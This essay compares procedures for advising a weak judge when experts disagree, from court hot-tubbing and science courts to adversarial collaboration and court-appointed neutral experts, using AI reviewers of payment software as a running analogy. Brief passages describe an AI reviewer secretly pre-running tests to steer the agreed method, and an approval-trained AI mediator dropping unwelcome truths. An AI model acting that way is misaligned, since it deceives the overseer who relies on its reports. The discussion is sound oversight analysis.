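The Australian reforms were a response to bias among experts. In an influential 1999 survey by Freckelton, Reddy and Selby, Australian judges and magistrates named bias the most serious problem with expert evidence. Edmond criticised the survey in a 2005 article, and in *Merton and the Hot Tub* he questions whether judges can recognise bias at all. Each side looks for an expert who already holds the view it needs, so an expert may be sincere and still one-sided. When such an expert refuses to compromise, the judge cannot tell loyalty to a client from honest conviction. If that is right, a survey of judges can measure only how often they suspect bias, not how often it occurs.

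Edmond also finds little evidence that hot-tubbing has reduced bias. The judges who praised the procedure had also introduced it, and he thinks they benefit most from it because it gives them more control and makes their decisions easier. He doubts that moving an expert a few yards across a courtroom changes much, since opposing experts already often sat in court and listened to each other.

Edmond expects that lawyers who cannot attend the conference will be more inclined to hire experts who will not concede anything there. That would make agreement harder to reach and favour the experienced professional witnesses whom the reformers disliked. He has no figures to support this prediction.

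He also worries that experts may agree too easily. A joint report can end the case, which spares them cross-examination, and they are still paid for their preparation. Three neurosurgeons meeting in private may share an interest in how the court treats neurosurgeons. The judge could not easily detect this from the joint report, because the experts have to explain only their disagreements. Once the experts agree on a point, the parties will find it hard to reopen.

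Edmond interviewed more than fifty experts, lawyers, judges and court staff in New South Wales. The lawyers tended to dislike concurrent evidence. The experts generally liked it, partly because it let them explain themselves and expose opponents they thought incompetent, but they doubted that they could do much to reduce disagreement. One expert always offered to write the joint report and was amazed that the other expert usually let him, because "you take control of the whole process". Another said that costs had fallen for the court but risen by 150% for his clients. Edmond chose the published extracts to bring out views that the judges' speeches omitted, so the extracts do not show how common each view is.

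He thinks the procedure can shorten trials and help judges understand experts, but that its supporters have exaggerated its other benefits. The claim that it saves time has the best support, though it rests on judges' guesses about how long a conventional hearing would have taken and leaves out the hours spent on the joint report. None of this evidence shows whether judges reached more correct decisions. Researchers would need cases where they already knew the right answer to test that.

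### The science court

In 1976 a US presidential task force proposed a similar procedure for scientific disputes that affect public policy. Its chairman, Arthur Kantrowitz, had suggested the idea in 1967, and journalists named it the science court. The court would decide only questions of fact. The law professor James Martin gives the example of saccharin in *Can Government Deal with Science?* (Martin, 1979). The court might decide whether saccharin causes cancer in people, and how much, but elected officials would decide whether to ban it.

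In the proposed science court, each side would submit a list of factual statements for the other to accept or challenge. A referee would try to resolve differences over wording. Unchallenged statements would stand, and the rest would go to a public hearing with cross-examination. The judges would be scientists from neighbouring fields, whom the task force expected to understand the evidence without having taken a side. Jurs (2010), in *Science Court*, explains that the judges' report would list the accepted statements, give findings on the disputed ones, and identify questions that nobody could yet answer.

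The sociologist Allan Mazur, a member of the task force, tried out the drafting stage on a dispute over high-voltage power lines in New York State. Mazur, Marino and Becker (1981), in *Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values*, describe what happened. Marino and Becker, who believed the lines were dangerous, began with three claims:

- Fields like those around the lines can have biological effects on people.
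- The lines are likely to have such effects.
- Nobody can show that these effects are harmless.

Mazur sent the list to four experts on the other side, and most of them replied that it was too vague to test. To refute the first claim, they would have had to rule out every possible effect on the body. Marino and Becker then wrote a more specific version, claiming that people exposed to the field of a 765-kilovolt line for as little as five years would be more likely to differ from unexposed people in growth, signs of stress, heart and nervous system function, and behaviour. They named measurements for each, such as height, blood pressure and reaction time, so researchers could test the claim by comparing exposed and unexposed people. Two of the four experts found it specific enough to say that they disagreed, while a third still considered it almost impossible to judge and suggested further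 changes.

The exchange also corrected a misunderstanding. Marino and Becker had thought one of their opponents considered biological effects impossible, but he told Mazur he did not. The two sides had argued for three years with almost no direct contact. Mazur wrote this account with Marino and Becker, who opposed the lines, so it may favour them, but the list clearly improved between its two versions.

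Mazur stopped there, partly because the experts who defended the lines would not take part in a debate. Some feared a debate would give their critics undeserved credibility. In *The Science Court* (Mazur, 1993), he reports the same pattern in every trial of the procedure. The side losing the policy fight wanted to take part, and the winning side had to be persuaded.

### Why nobody tested it in full

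For a few months a full test seemed likely. About 250 people attended a meeting on the proposal in September 1976, and by January 1977 the leaders of 28 scientific organisations had endorsed an experiment. Jimmy Carter had supported the principle during his campaign, but after he replaced Gerald Ford as president, his administration let the plan drop. The governor of Minnesota suggested a science court for another power-line dispute in 1977, and a mediator spent months trying to arrange one, but the parties never agreed to it.

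Some critics feared that a court's rulings would stifle dissent in science. Others argued that nobody can separate facts from values, since even the choice of questions depends on what people care about. Mazur replies that he and his colleagues separated the two repeatedly without serious trouble. They needed only statements that both sides could test whatever policy they preferred, even if those statements were not free of all values. Kantrowitz blamed politicians, who he thought did not want an institution that limited what they could claim as scientific fact.

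The small trials that did take place, mostly at universities, changed Mazur's mind about the design. He found that the most useful result was usually the list of facts both sides accepted and a shorter list of those they still disputed. None of the remaining disputes could be resolved, usually because suitable data did not exist. A panel of judges could only have confirmed this, so he concluded that the science court did not need judges. A referee could help the two sides write the lists and leave policymakers to draw their own conclusions.

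That conclusion may hold for disputes like the one over power lines, where the missing evidence would take years to collect. It is less convincing for the payment software, where checking a log could settle whether the reference numbers match. *Pursuing Transparency through Science Courts* (Field, 2000) raises another difficulty, which is that people who benefit from the existing situation usually bargain only when they might otherwise lose. Somebody may therefore need the power to rule against them, if only by declaring their evidence inadequate. The US Tax Court can rule against a party that will not stipulate, but Mazur had no such power over the experts who declined to debate. The manager can refuse to release the change until A has answered every line that B proposes.

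## The case for consensus-building outside court

Mazur could not force reluctant experts to debate, and mediators outside court usually lack that power too, so they need a procedure that both sides will join willingly. One solution is for opponents to agree on how to investigate a question before either side can tell whom the result will favour. Another is to look directly for a statement that everyone can accept. A weak judge needs to know whether the sides agreed on a method or on a conclusion, because the two can fail in different ways.

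### Joint fact-finding

In a typical planning dispute, the developer hires one consultant, the residents hire another, and officials have to choose between two reports. Mediators such as Lawrence Susskind and John Ehrmann promoted joint fact-finding as an alternative. The MIT Science Impact Collaborative's *Joint Fact-Finding* describes the steps:

1. The parties decide together which scientific and technical questions matter.
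2. They work out what they need to know and how somebody could find it out.
3. They commission studies from experts whom they all trust.
4. They receive the results together and assess them.

*A Dialogue, Not a Diatribe* (Karl, Susskind and Wallace, 2007), an article on joint fact-finding, opens with a quip by the congressman Sherwood Boehlert that people in Washington favour science-based decisions until the science becomes inconvenient. In joint fact-finding, the parties commit to the study before they know whether its findings will be inconvenient.

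In western Maine in the 1990s, residents, health officials and the local paper mill formed the Northern Oxford County Coalition after a television programme called their valley "Cancer Valley". They worked together on studies of cancer rates and air quality. Such figures can show whether a town has more cancer than expected, but they cannot show that a mill caused it. People can therefore accept the same figures and still disagree about the mill. The MIT Science Impact Collaborative also concedes that shared results do not guarantee agreement, because the parties still have different values and may interpret the data differently.

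Much of the evidence that the method works comes from mediators. In *Refining and testing joint fact-finding for environmental dispute resolution*, Gamman, McCreary and Brooks (2001) draw on ten years of disputes that their firm mediated, which they describe as a success in their subtitle. They know the cases well, but they have a financial interest in the method because they sell it as a service.

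### Adversarial collaboration

Scientists who disagree usually exchange published critiques and replies. In an adversarial collaboration, they design and run an experiment together. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) used this approach to study a well-known error of judgment.

Psychologists had described a woman called Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about discrimination. Most people thought she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky believed people were judging how well Linda fitted a stereotype. They found the same error when they asked separate groups to estimate how many women like Linda were "bank tellers" or "bank tellers and active feminists".

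Hertwig suspected that some people had misread the second phrase as meaning both groups combined, as "friends and colleagues" usually does. He proposed "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement", which is hard to misread that way, and predicted that the error would disappear. Kahneman accepted the wording but predicted that the error would remain. Mellers arbitrated and collected the data.

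They allowed each side one more experiment after the first. The table gives the average estimates, out of 100 women like Linda, with the phrases shortened. Each person judged only one of the three phrases.

| Experiment | "Bank tellers" | "Bank tellers and feminists" | "Bank tellers and are feminists" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: people also judged one unrelated category | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| Hertwig's: no other category | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
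| Kahneman's: five other categories, which people ranked first | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |

The first experiment went as Kahneman had predicted. In the second, the error disappeared with Hertwig's wording, a result Kahneman called "a complete surprise". He guessed that comparing Linda with other categories encouraged people to think in stereotypes, so he added more categories, and the error came back.

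Afterwards, Hertwig conceded that ambiguous wording was only one cause of the error, and Kahneman conceded that people sometimes override the stereotype. They agreed that the extra categories mattered but disagreed about why. Kahneman thought the first and third experiments had ruled out ambiguity as the explanation, while Hertwig thought it was too early to say that ambiguity played no part.

From this experience and an earlier protocol of Kahneman's, they drew up advice for others:

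- Before the first study, each side identifies results that would change its mind, at least to some extent, and explains how it would interpret an unwelcome result. The arbiter writes this down.
- Both sides accept that the first study will be inconclusive, and each may propose another.
- The arbiter controls the data and may publish with only one side if the other stops cooperating.
- The article states the agreed conclusions, and each side explains any remaining disagreement in a discussion of limited length.

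In an ordinary agreed account, either side can veto a fact it dislikes, so relevant facts can be left out. The arbiter's right to publish limits this veto. A side can still refuse a design, but it can't suppress a result it dislikes.

An *Erratum* (2001) acknowledged that the method was not new. Edwin Locke had written to point out that he had worked on a similar project with two opponents, Gary Latham and Miriam Erez.

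### The consciousness experiment

In the best-known recent example, which took seven years, the Cogitate Consortium tested two theories of how the brain produces conscious experience. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, especially through the prefrontal cortex at the front. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how much a network of neurons can influence itself as a whole, and the relevant network is probably towards the back of the brain.

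In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds and recorded brain activity with three methods. Supporters of workspace theory predicted a burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex when an image appeared and another when it disappeared. Supporters of integrated information theory predicted that certain areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as the person saw the image. Both camps helped set the pass and fail criteria in advance, and neutral teams collected and analysed the data.

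The second burst and the sustained synchrony were largely missing. Each theory also had some successes. Activity at the back of the brain lasted about as long as the image, and activity at the front showed whether a person was looking at a face or an object.

Neither camp gave up its theory. According to Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* (2023), Melanie Boly, who supports integrated information theory, said the missing synchrony might be due to "sampling limitations". She had a point, since only 12 of the electrodes inside patients' skulls were in the relevant visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. In their written response, her side also said they might have predicted synchrony at the wrong frequency. Stanislas Dehaene, the main developer of workspace theory, suggested that participants' minds had wandered before the image disappeared.

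A later reply, *GNW theoretical framework and the 'Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace'*, objects more broadly that the experiment could not test the theory's most central predictions, which concern the difference between conscious and unconscious processing, because everyone could see the images clearly. This concern at least partly predates the results. Quanta Magazine reports that Dehaene had preferred, from the planning stage, a second experiment in which people would miss some of the images. The experiment that finished first was the one that Giulio Tononi, who developed the rival theory, had liked best.

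Kahneman, who advised the project leaders, had warned them to expect this. In his experience, adversaries faced with an inconvenient result do not change their minds. Instead, "their IQ leaps 15 points" as they find ways to explain it.

His warning may be slightly too pessimistic. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed 29 scholars from 13 projects for *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*. About 34% said they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24% said neither had, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. One team found that its results had appeared to contradict an existing model partly because of its own analytical choice. But nobody said the results had favoured the other side. Some of the scholars may have been right, and those who lost may have been less willing to answer the survey, but the pattern looks like self-serving interpretation. The survey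 also misses people who quit, because all 29 had finished or nearly finished a project.

A weak judge needs to learn something from the adversaries' joint work, whether or not they change their own minds. The neuroscientist Anil Seth defends the method on those grounds, saying in an article by Zimmer (2025) that the most anyone can hope for is that other people change their minds. Cogitate made that difficult, because Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner and invited readers to weigh the evidence themselves, which a layperson could hardly do.

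### Double crux

The Center for Applied Rationality, a Californian non-profit that teaches reasoning skills, developed double crux, a method for two people who disagree. They first state their disagreement as precisely as they can. Each then looks for a crux in their own reasoning, which is a belief that would change their mind if it turned out to be false. They compare cruxes until they find a claim that one of them believes, the other doesn't, and both positions depend on. They then investigate that claim instead of the original question. If it is still too hard to settle, they look for another crux beneath it.

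For A and B, the shared crux is whether the software reuses the original reference number, which they can check in the log. Many disagreements do not depend so heavily on one fact, and people who hold a belief for a dozen modest reasons may have no crux to find. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 2100. One group put the chance at 20% and the other at 0.12%. They searched for questions that would have answers by 2030 and whose answers would bring their estimates closer together. Neither group changed its estimate much during the study, and the researchers expected one of the best questions to close the gap by only about one percentage point.

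### Briefing papers for citizens' panels

The political scientist James Fishkin designed the deliberative poll to find out what the public would think about an issue if people had time to study it. The organisers survey a random sample of citizens and send them a briefing paper, which a committee representing rival interests has already checked for accuracy and balance. The citizens then discuss the issue in small groups with moderators, question experts who hold opposing views, and take the survey again.

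The members of this committee only have to agree that the paper presents each side's arguments fairly, even if they disagree about what should happen. This produces an agreed account of their disagreement, which gives a weak judge more information than a list of undisputed facts would.

Texas electricity companies held eight such polls between 1996 and 1998 to help plan their future supply. Consumer groups, environmentalists and large industrial customers were among those who reviewed the materials. On average, the share of participants willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%. People clearly changed their minds after reading about and discussing the issue, but the question was about what they would pay for, so there is no correct answer to check their new views against.

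The committee can correct a distorted argument if the distortion would hurt one of its members. It is less likely to add an option that none of its members wants, and the citizens cannot easily notice that such an option is missing.

### An AI mediator

These procedures need a skilled person to draft text that opponents will accept. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to do the drafting. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas.

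Tessler and colleagues used people's ratings to train a system to write statements that maximise a group's approval. Members of a small group each write down their opinion on a social or political question. The system generates several possible group statements, predicts how each member would rank them, and presents the one likely to have the widest support. The members criticise it, and the system revises it in light of their criticisms.

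The experiments involved 5,734 people. They preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators about 56% of the time, and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were less divided after using the system, but Tessler and colleagues found no such effect when people only shared their opinions. The most successful statements included minority views while respecting the majority's position.

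Later writers have mostly discussed what these results mean. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts that the findings are statistically sound, but argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships involved in deliberation. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* notes that researchers have done relatively little to test how well language models support deliberation, despite the speculation about it.

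The main concern for a weak judge is that the system is trained to maximise approval. This rewards it for leaving out a true sentence that annoys half the group and for keeping a false one that everybody believes. The problem resembles judge hacking, except that the system must please the parties themselves. Most of the questions had no correct answer, so the experiments could not show whether this happened, and the ratings for informativeness measured only whether readers felt informed.

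### Why agree on the method first

Advocates of joint fact-finding and adversarial collaboration argue that agreement on a method is harder to manipulate than agreement on a conclusion. Suppose that on Monday the two reviewers agree to have an engineer simulate a bank that takes a customer's money but doesn't respond. They also agree that the company will hold the change back if any simulated customer pays twice. A expects the software to pass, so it has no reason to refuse. When the software fails on Tuesday, A has already accepted the test and what a failure would mean. If the reviewers had waited until then to decide what to tell the manager, A could have refused to sign any sentence about the test.

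Research on consciousness gives some support to the idea that control over the method matters. Quanta Magazine describes a survey by Itay Yaron of more than 400 published experiments, which found that an experiment's design alone largely predicted which theory it would support. So when each camp chooses its own methods, its findings may be little evidence of who is right. An opponent who helps choose the design can object while it can still be changed.

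The same finding suggests how a determined adviser would try to cheat. If A had secretly run the test on Sunday, it would argue on Monday for a different one. Agreeing on a test in advance protects the manager only if neither reviewer already knows the result, and an AI reviewer can easily run thousands of tests in private. She should therefore ask for a record of every test either reviewer has already run.

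Negotiation can also weaken a test without any cheating. Researchers in another consciousness project, Intrepid, explain in *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* that every theory must make some prediction about the chosen experiment, so the participants may compromise on a test of something peripheral to the theories. Critics made a similar complaint about Cogitate. The neuroscientist Hakwan Lau, who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, wrote that it was hard to argue convincingly that the project meaningfully tested the theories. Lau has a theory of his own, but Zimmer also quotes the psychologist Joel Snyder, who objected that other theories could have produced the same predictions.

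An agreed method also doesn't stop people from reinterpreting the result. Boly's and Dehaene's responses show that after-the-fact rationalisation persisted, although the University of Birmingham's *Landmark study puts leading theories of consciousness to the test* claims that registering the predictions, methods and interpretations in advance eliminated it. Registration did leave a public record that readers could check those responses against. Without it, few outsiders would have known that the missing second burst was a failed prediction.

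Cogitate still had no formal way to combine its mixed results into a score. The Intrepid researchers are trying to fill that gap. In *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot*, they describe registering every prediction in advance and a statistical scheme for comparing how well the theories did. If both camps accept the scheme, they will have less room to argue later about which results mattered most.

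### Acceptance and accuracy

The people who run these procedures often measure success by whether the parties are satisfied. *Types of ECR Processes*, a US government guide to environmental conflict resolution, says that consensus building can improve the information behind a decision and also aims to resolve controversies "in ways that all interests find acceptable". A statement can be acceptable to all interests and still be false. Most participants in Isch and colleagues' survey considered their joint project better than their other work, and 27 of the 29 would collaborate with an adversary again, though nine of those had reservations. Isch and colleagues recorded these opinions but did not measure the quality of the work.

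Deliberative polls come closer to measuring accuracy. Organisers often include factual questions in both surveys, and participants usually answer more of them correctly the second time. But the questions tend to cover topics in the briefing paper, so a better score shows that people learned what was in it. That is useful only if the committee got the facts right and left out nothing important.

The Linda experiments offer a more direct check, because other researchers could repeat them. In *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (2021), Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues did so with 1,032 people. They found the error again for Linda and no support for Hertwig's explanation that people had misread the wording. They found no error for a second character, James, and FORRT classes the replication's overall outcome as mixed.

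On the wording, at least, Kahneman's position has held up better than the joint article's compromise, which treated ambiguity as one cause among several. A reader in 2001 who took a position midway between the two men would have given Hertwig's explanation too much credit. This is a single case, and the replication may not settle what happens when people judge Linda without any other category. But the reader could have corrected the mistake, because the article reported the estimates from all three experiments and included each man's separate explanation of why he still disagreed.

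## The case for a neutral expert chosen by the court

Whether the two sides argue or agree on an account, the judge hears only what they choose to tell her. She could instead appoint her own adviser. This is most appealing when the sides' experts are so far apart that she cannot tell which is closer to the truth. When Oracle sued Google over mobile software, Oracle's estimates of its losses ranged from $1.4 billion to $6.1 billion, while Google's ranged from zero to $100 million. The judge appointed an economist to make an independent estimate, as Sidak (2013) recounts in *Court-Appointed Neutral Economic Experts*.

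Hired experts may come to favour the side that pays them, but even honest experts can mislead a judge, because lawyers decide which of them she hears. *Scientists as Experts Serving the Court*, an essay from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, explains that a party who dislikes one expert's opinion can hire another, and the court usually doesn't learn about the first. Suppose nine engineers in ten think the payment software is unsafe. If each side may consult as many engineers as it likes but present only one, the manager will hear one on each side and may conclude that the profession is evenly divided.

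The American judge Richard Posner argued that a neutral expert helps even a judge or jury who cannot fully follow the evidence, because "they will know that he has no axe to grind" and can take some of his testimony on faith. Sidak, who served as Posner's neutral expert in a patent case, agrees. He also runs an economics consultancy, so he might benefit if courts appointed more neutral experts.

### Appointing an expert under Rule 706

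US federal judges have this power under *Rule 706* of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which sets out the procedure:

1. The judge or either party raises the idea. The judge may ask the parties for objections and nominations, but she can appoint anyone who is willing, whether or not the parties agree.
2. She explains the expert's duties in writing or at a conference that the parties can attend.
3. The expert reports any findings to both parties.
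4. Either party may question the expert under oath before the trial, call the expert to testify, and cross-examine.
5. In most civil cases the parties pay the fee in shares that the judge sets, and the loser may later have to reimburse the winner. Public funds cover criminal cases and disputes over compensation for property the government takes.

The judge decides whether to let the jury know that the court chose the expert. Both sides may still call their own experts. The committee that drafted the rule acknowledged the complaint that court-appointed experts acquire an "aura of infallibility" they have not earned. It also expected the mere possibility of an appointment to have a sobering effect on hired experts.

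### Why judges seldom use it

Cecil and Willging (1993), in *Court-Appointed Experts*, studied why judges so rarely use this power. They surveyed all 537 active federal district judges for the Federal Judicial Center, the research body of the federal courts. Of the 431 who replied, 86 had ever appointed an expert under the rule, and 45 of those had done so only once. Yet 87% of the judges who answered a second question thought such experts could help in at least some kinds of case, most often patent disputes.

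Cecil and Willging then interviewed 68 of the judges who had made appointments, and some who had not. They asked 81 judges why appointments were so rare, and many gave more than one reason.

| Reason | Judges who gave it |
|---|---|
| An appointment is an extraordinary step that few cases need | 50 |
| Respect for the adversarial system | 39 |
| Difficulty finding a suitable neutral expert | 14 |
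| Difficulty arranging payment | 14 |
| Judges recognise the need too late | 13 |
| Judges do not know the procedure well | 11 |

Some of these obstacles are worst where a neutral expert would be most useful. If one party is too poor to hire an expert, the judge hears only the other side's expert. But that party cannot pay half of a neutral expert's fee either, and most judges were unwilling to charge the whole fee to its opponent. The parties also rarely suggest an appointment, and a judge who doesn't understand the subject may not realise she needs help until the trial is about to start.

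Judges who did appoint an expert had usually found the parties' evidence inadequate. One had to decide whether a planned school for disabled children would stand on an earthquake fault. Both sides brought outstanding experts, who in the judge's words "had become advocates". He could have ruled against the plaintiffs for failing to prove their case, but the defendants had denied access for the sort of test that might have settled the question. So he reopened the case after the trial and appointed an expert, who recommended specific tests. The court ordered the tests, which ruled out the danger. This is probably the best use of a neutral expert in the study, because the judge relied on a test result instead of a third expert's opinion.

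Only 6 of 66 judges said they had trouble finding a neutral expert, perhaps because many turned to their own contacts. In 29 cases the judge found the expert through personal or professional contacts, and a few judges appointed friends. In another 18 the parties supplied the names. Cecil and Willging found no sign that these informal methods had caused harm, but they worried that a judge's acquaintances might represent a narrow range of professional opinion.

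### How much influence the expert has

Cecil and Willging also asked judges whether the disputed issue had been resolved in line with the expert's advice. Of the 58 who answered, 51 said yes and 2 said no. Two others said the expert had only explained the technical issues, and three said the expert's information had been combined with other evidence. In the two cases where the result differed from the advice, the judge had decided on legal grounds separate from the technical question.

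These figures suggest that neutral experts have a lot of influence, but they don't measure whether the experts were right, because nobody compared the decisions with answers known to be correct. If a judge adopted an expert's serious mistake, Cecil and Willging would have counted the result as consistent with the advice.

The figures may also exaggerate the expert's influence, since a decision counts as consistent even if the judge would have reached it alone. Of the 51 judges, 21 volunteered that the expert was not the only factor, or even the most important one. Seven of their cases settled after the expert reported, and in the other 14 the expert mainly helped the judge understand and weigh the parties' evidence. Cecil and Willging had not asked about this, so other judges may have felt the same without mentioning it. They also point out that judges appoint experts when the evidence is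 missing or evenly balanced, and a third opinion will then naturally sway the decision.

Juries seemed to defer as well. In one group of cases, a court-appointed doctor examined many workers who claimed their working conditions had injured them. The juries followed the doctor's findings on every worker, sometimes in the worker's favour and sometimes not.

Experiments with mock jurors give less consistent results. In *Of Juries and Court-Appointed Experts*, Brekke, Enko and colleagues (1991) showed a videotaped re-enactment of a rape trial to 686 registered voters, of whom 540 deliberated as jurors and 146 were alternates who did not. They varied whether the expert discussed the psychological effects of rape or a lie-detector test, whether the expert testified for one side or as a neutral, and whether the testimony was one-sided or balanced. A control group saw no expert. Jurors gave the neutral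 expert no extra weight, but those who deliberated were less responsive to the content of the testimony when the expert was neutral. They may have examined neutral testimony less closely, in which case they might be less likely to notice its mistakes.

In Cooper and Hall's *Reaction of mock jurors to testimony of a court appointed expert* (2000), mock jurors judged a civil claim for an injury in a car accident. All heard a medical expert from each side, and some also heard a court-appointed expert who supported either the plaintiff or the defendant. The plaintiff was always an individual, while the defendant was sometimes a company. Jurors sided with the court's expert in every version except when that expert favoured a company. Cooper and Hall suggest that the jurors relied on mental shortcuts. If so, "trust the court's expert" is a strong shortcut, but sympathy for an individual against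 a company can override it. Cooper and Hall's design is closer than Brekke and colleagues' to a typical real appointment, in which the neutral expert breaks a tie between two others. This may be why they found more deference.

### The breast implant panels

Some evidence about accuracy comes from the 1990s, when thousands of women sued the makers of silicone breast implants, claiming that the implants caused diseases of the immune system and connective tissue. Two federal judges appointed panels of scientists, and *Neutral Science Panels* (Hooper, Cecil and Willging, 2001) compares the panels.

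In Oregon, Judge Robert Jones had to decide whether the plaintiffs' scientific experts in about seventy cases were reliable enough to testify. He asked his cousin, a medical professor, to help find advisers, and appointed four. Their work took about four months and cost $76,000, including the professor's fee. Three found little scientific support for the plaintiffs' experts. The fourth, an epidemiologist, thought the plaintiffs' epidemiologists had generally used accepted methods, but Jones excluded their testimony on other grounds. Because the advisers wrote separate reports, the plaintiffs' lawyers could see this difference and object that the judge had gone against one of his own advisers.

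Judge Sam Pointer managed some 27,000 implant cases from across the country. A six-member panel helped him choose an immunologist, an epidemiologist, a rheumatologist and a toxicologist, and spent about half its time checking candidates for conflicts of interest. Pointer asked the four scientists whether published research showed that implants caused disease, and whether reasonable scientists might disagree with their conclusions. The second question is valuable because a weak judge who hears from only one source cannot otherwise tell whether an opinion is settled or contested.

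The parties sent the scientists more than 2,000 documents. In November 1998, the scientists reported that they had found no good evidence that implants caused these diseases. The process took three years. The panel cost about $940,000, and the parties paid over $1.1 million more for lawyers to represent the scientists.

Hooper and colleagues report that both panels' findings agreed with those of other independent scientific reviews, including a 1999 review by the Institute of Medicine. This agreement is much better evidence of accuracy than the survey, because people outside the litigation reached the same conclusions. But the panels and the other reviewers presumably read many of the same studies, so a flaw in that research could have misled all of them.

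While questioning the panel under oath, the plaintiffs' lawyers learned that one of Pointer's scientists had raised money from manufacturers for an unrelated conference. The scientist had told the selection panel about a $5,000 contribution from one manufacturer, but not about $500 from another, and had also accepted $750 for attending a half-day meeting. A statistician on the scientist's team was doing work paid for by a foreign subsidiary of one of the manufacturers, and nobody had checked the statistician for conflicts. Under the screening form, scientists were supposed to report any changes to the selection panel, which had since dissolved.

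Pointer ruled that the scientist's work was unbiased and kept the panel's report, but he let the lawyers ask about the payments in the videotaped testimony that later juries might see. The plaintiffs' lawyers argued that industry now funds so much research that nobody can find a truly neutral scientist. Pointer replied that excluding everyone with contacts with industry would rule out many of the best-qualified people. He may well have been right about this scientist, but he learned of the payments only because the side harmed by the report had the motive, money and legal power to look for them.

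### England's single joint expert

In England and Wales, a neutral expert can replace the parties' experts, whereas in American courts one usually joins them. Under rule 35.7 of *The Civil Procedure Rules 1998*, if two or more parties want to submit expert evidence on an issue, the court may direct that only one expert give it. If the parties can't agree on an expert, the court may choose one from a list they have prepared or decide on another method of selection. The rules also let each side instruct this single joint expert, provided it sends the other side a copy of the instructions at the same time. Under the Ministry of Justice's *Part 35*, each side may then put written questions to the expert about the report, but only once and within 28 days of receiving it.

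Appointing a neutral expert is meant to make experts more independent and to save money, according to the Open University's *The Civil Procedure Rules*. American judges regard such an appointment as an extraordinary step, but under the practice direction that the Ministry of Justice publishes with the English rules, courts should use a single expert wherever possible.

An English judge does not have to accept the expert's opinion. Bond Solon's *Jointly instructed expert witnesses remain subject to judicial scrutiny* describes a 2026 High Court case, *UAB Business Enterprise v Oneta*, about whether a settlement agreement was genuine. The joint expert concluded that the claimant had written the disputed signature, but that somebody had probably created the rest of the document around it. The judge rejected this opinion and found the agreement authentic. Nobody had told the expert how the parties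 had made, stapled and stored the document, or the condition of the scrap paper before they printed on it. The judge thought this history explained the marks the expert had found suspicious.

The judge could correct the expert because the missing facts were about staples and scrap paper, which anyone can understand. The judge would have found it much harder to notice a mistake about how to analyse handwriting. The manager has the same difficulty. If she gives a neutral engineer the new code but not the bank's technical rules, the engineer may wrongly assume that the bank ignores all repeated requests, and she won't be able to tell from the report that a document was missing.

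### One adviser whose errors nobody is paid to find

The main objection to neutral experts is that the court replaces two advisers whose biases are known with one whose mistakes could lie in any direction. A hired expert faces an opponent paid to expose mistakes, but a lone neutral expert may not. One judge told Cecil and Willging that "to appoint an expert is to decide the case", because few experts are truly neutral and most will follow their own values.

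The danger is greatest when a profession is divided. Suppose 70% of engineers would consider the payment software unsafe and 30% would consider it safe. If the manager picks one at random, she has a 30% chance of getting the minority view, and she won't know it's the minority view. If she picks three and asks for separate reports, she has only a 2.7% chance of hearing the minority view alone and a 63% chance of seeing that engineers disagree. But three reports cost more than one, and a joint report could hide the disagreement.

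Supporters can answer that somebody is usually paid to find the errors. Almost any report hurts one side, and under Rule 706 that side keeps its own experts and can cross-examine the neutral one, as the plaintiffs' lawyers did with Pointer's panel. The objection applies more strongly to the single joint expert, because a party without its own expert may not know what to ask. But the right to cross-examine does not guarantee a thorough challenge. Cecil and Willging heard of no case in which the questioning of a court-appointed expert was rigorous.

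A challenge also helps only if the judge can tell a good objection from a bad one. Suppose the neutral expert is wrong in 10% of cases, and the losing side exposes half of those errors. If the judge never accepts a false objection, she will be wrong in only 5% of cases. But if the losing side also talks her out of one correct report in twenty, she will be wrong in 9.5% of cases, almost as often as without the challenge. A weak judge therefore benefits most when the losing side has to support its objection with something she can check, such as a test or a missing document.

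When many cases depend on the same expert, the errors in those cases are also not independent. Pointer's panel was meant to give courts across the country a consistent basis for thousands of decisions, and it saved them from paying for dozens of separate panels. A mistake in its report would have spread just as widely. Separate experts would have contradicted one another in some cases, which is expensive and unfair to the parties, but the courts would have seen from the contradictions that something was wrong.

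A neutral expert seems most useful as an addition to the parties' arguments. The expert can tell the judge how widely specialists share each side's opinion, and can suggest a test that neither side wants to propose. Replacing the parties' experts is easier to justify when the stakes are modest and a second opinion would cost more than the likely error. *John H. Wigmore on the Abolition of Partisan Experts* similarly concludes that court-appointed experts may suit civil and family disputes better than criminal trials, where an open contest of honest opinions is most helpful.

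### If the neutral expert is an AI model

An AI model would remove several of the obstacles that the judges in Cecil and Willging's study described. It could report on every change to the payment software within minutes and at little cost, so the manager would not have to save it for extraordinary cases. But if she used the same model every time, its blind spots would affect every release, just as a mistake by Pointer's panel would have affected thousands of lawsuits.

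Its neutrality would also be harder to establish. If A and B are copies of one model, a third copy would share their blind spots, and even a model from another developer may have learned from similar data. The manager could adapt the questionnaire that Pointer's selection panel used, and ask who trained the model, what the training rewarded, and whether its developer also sells the coding agent that wrote the change. The answers would show a commercial interest, but not a blind spot that the developer doesn't know about.

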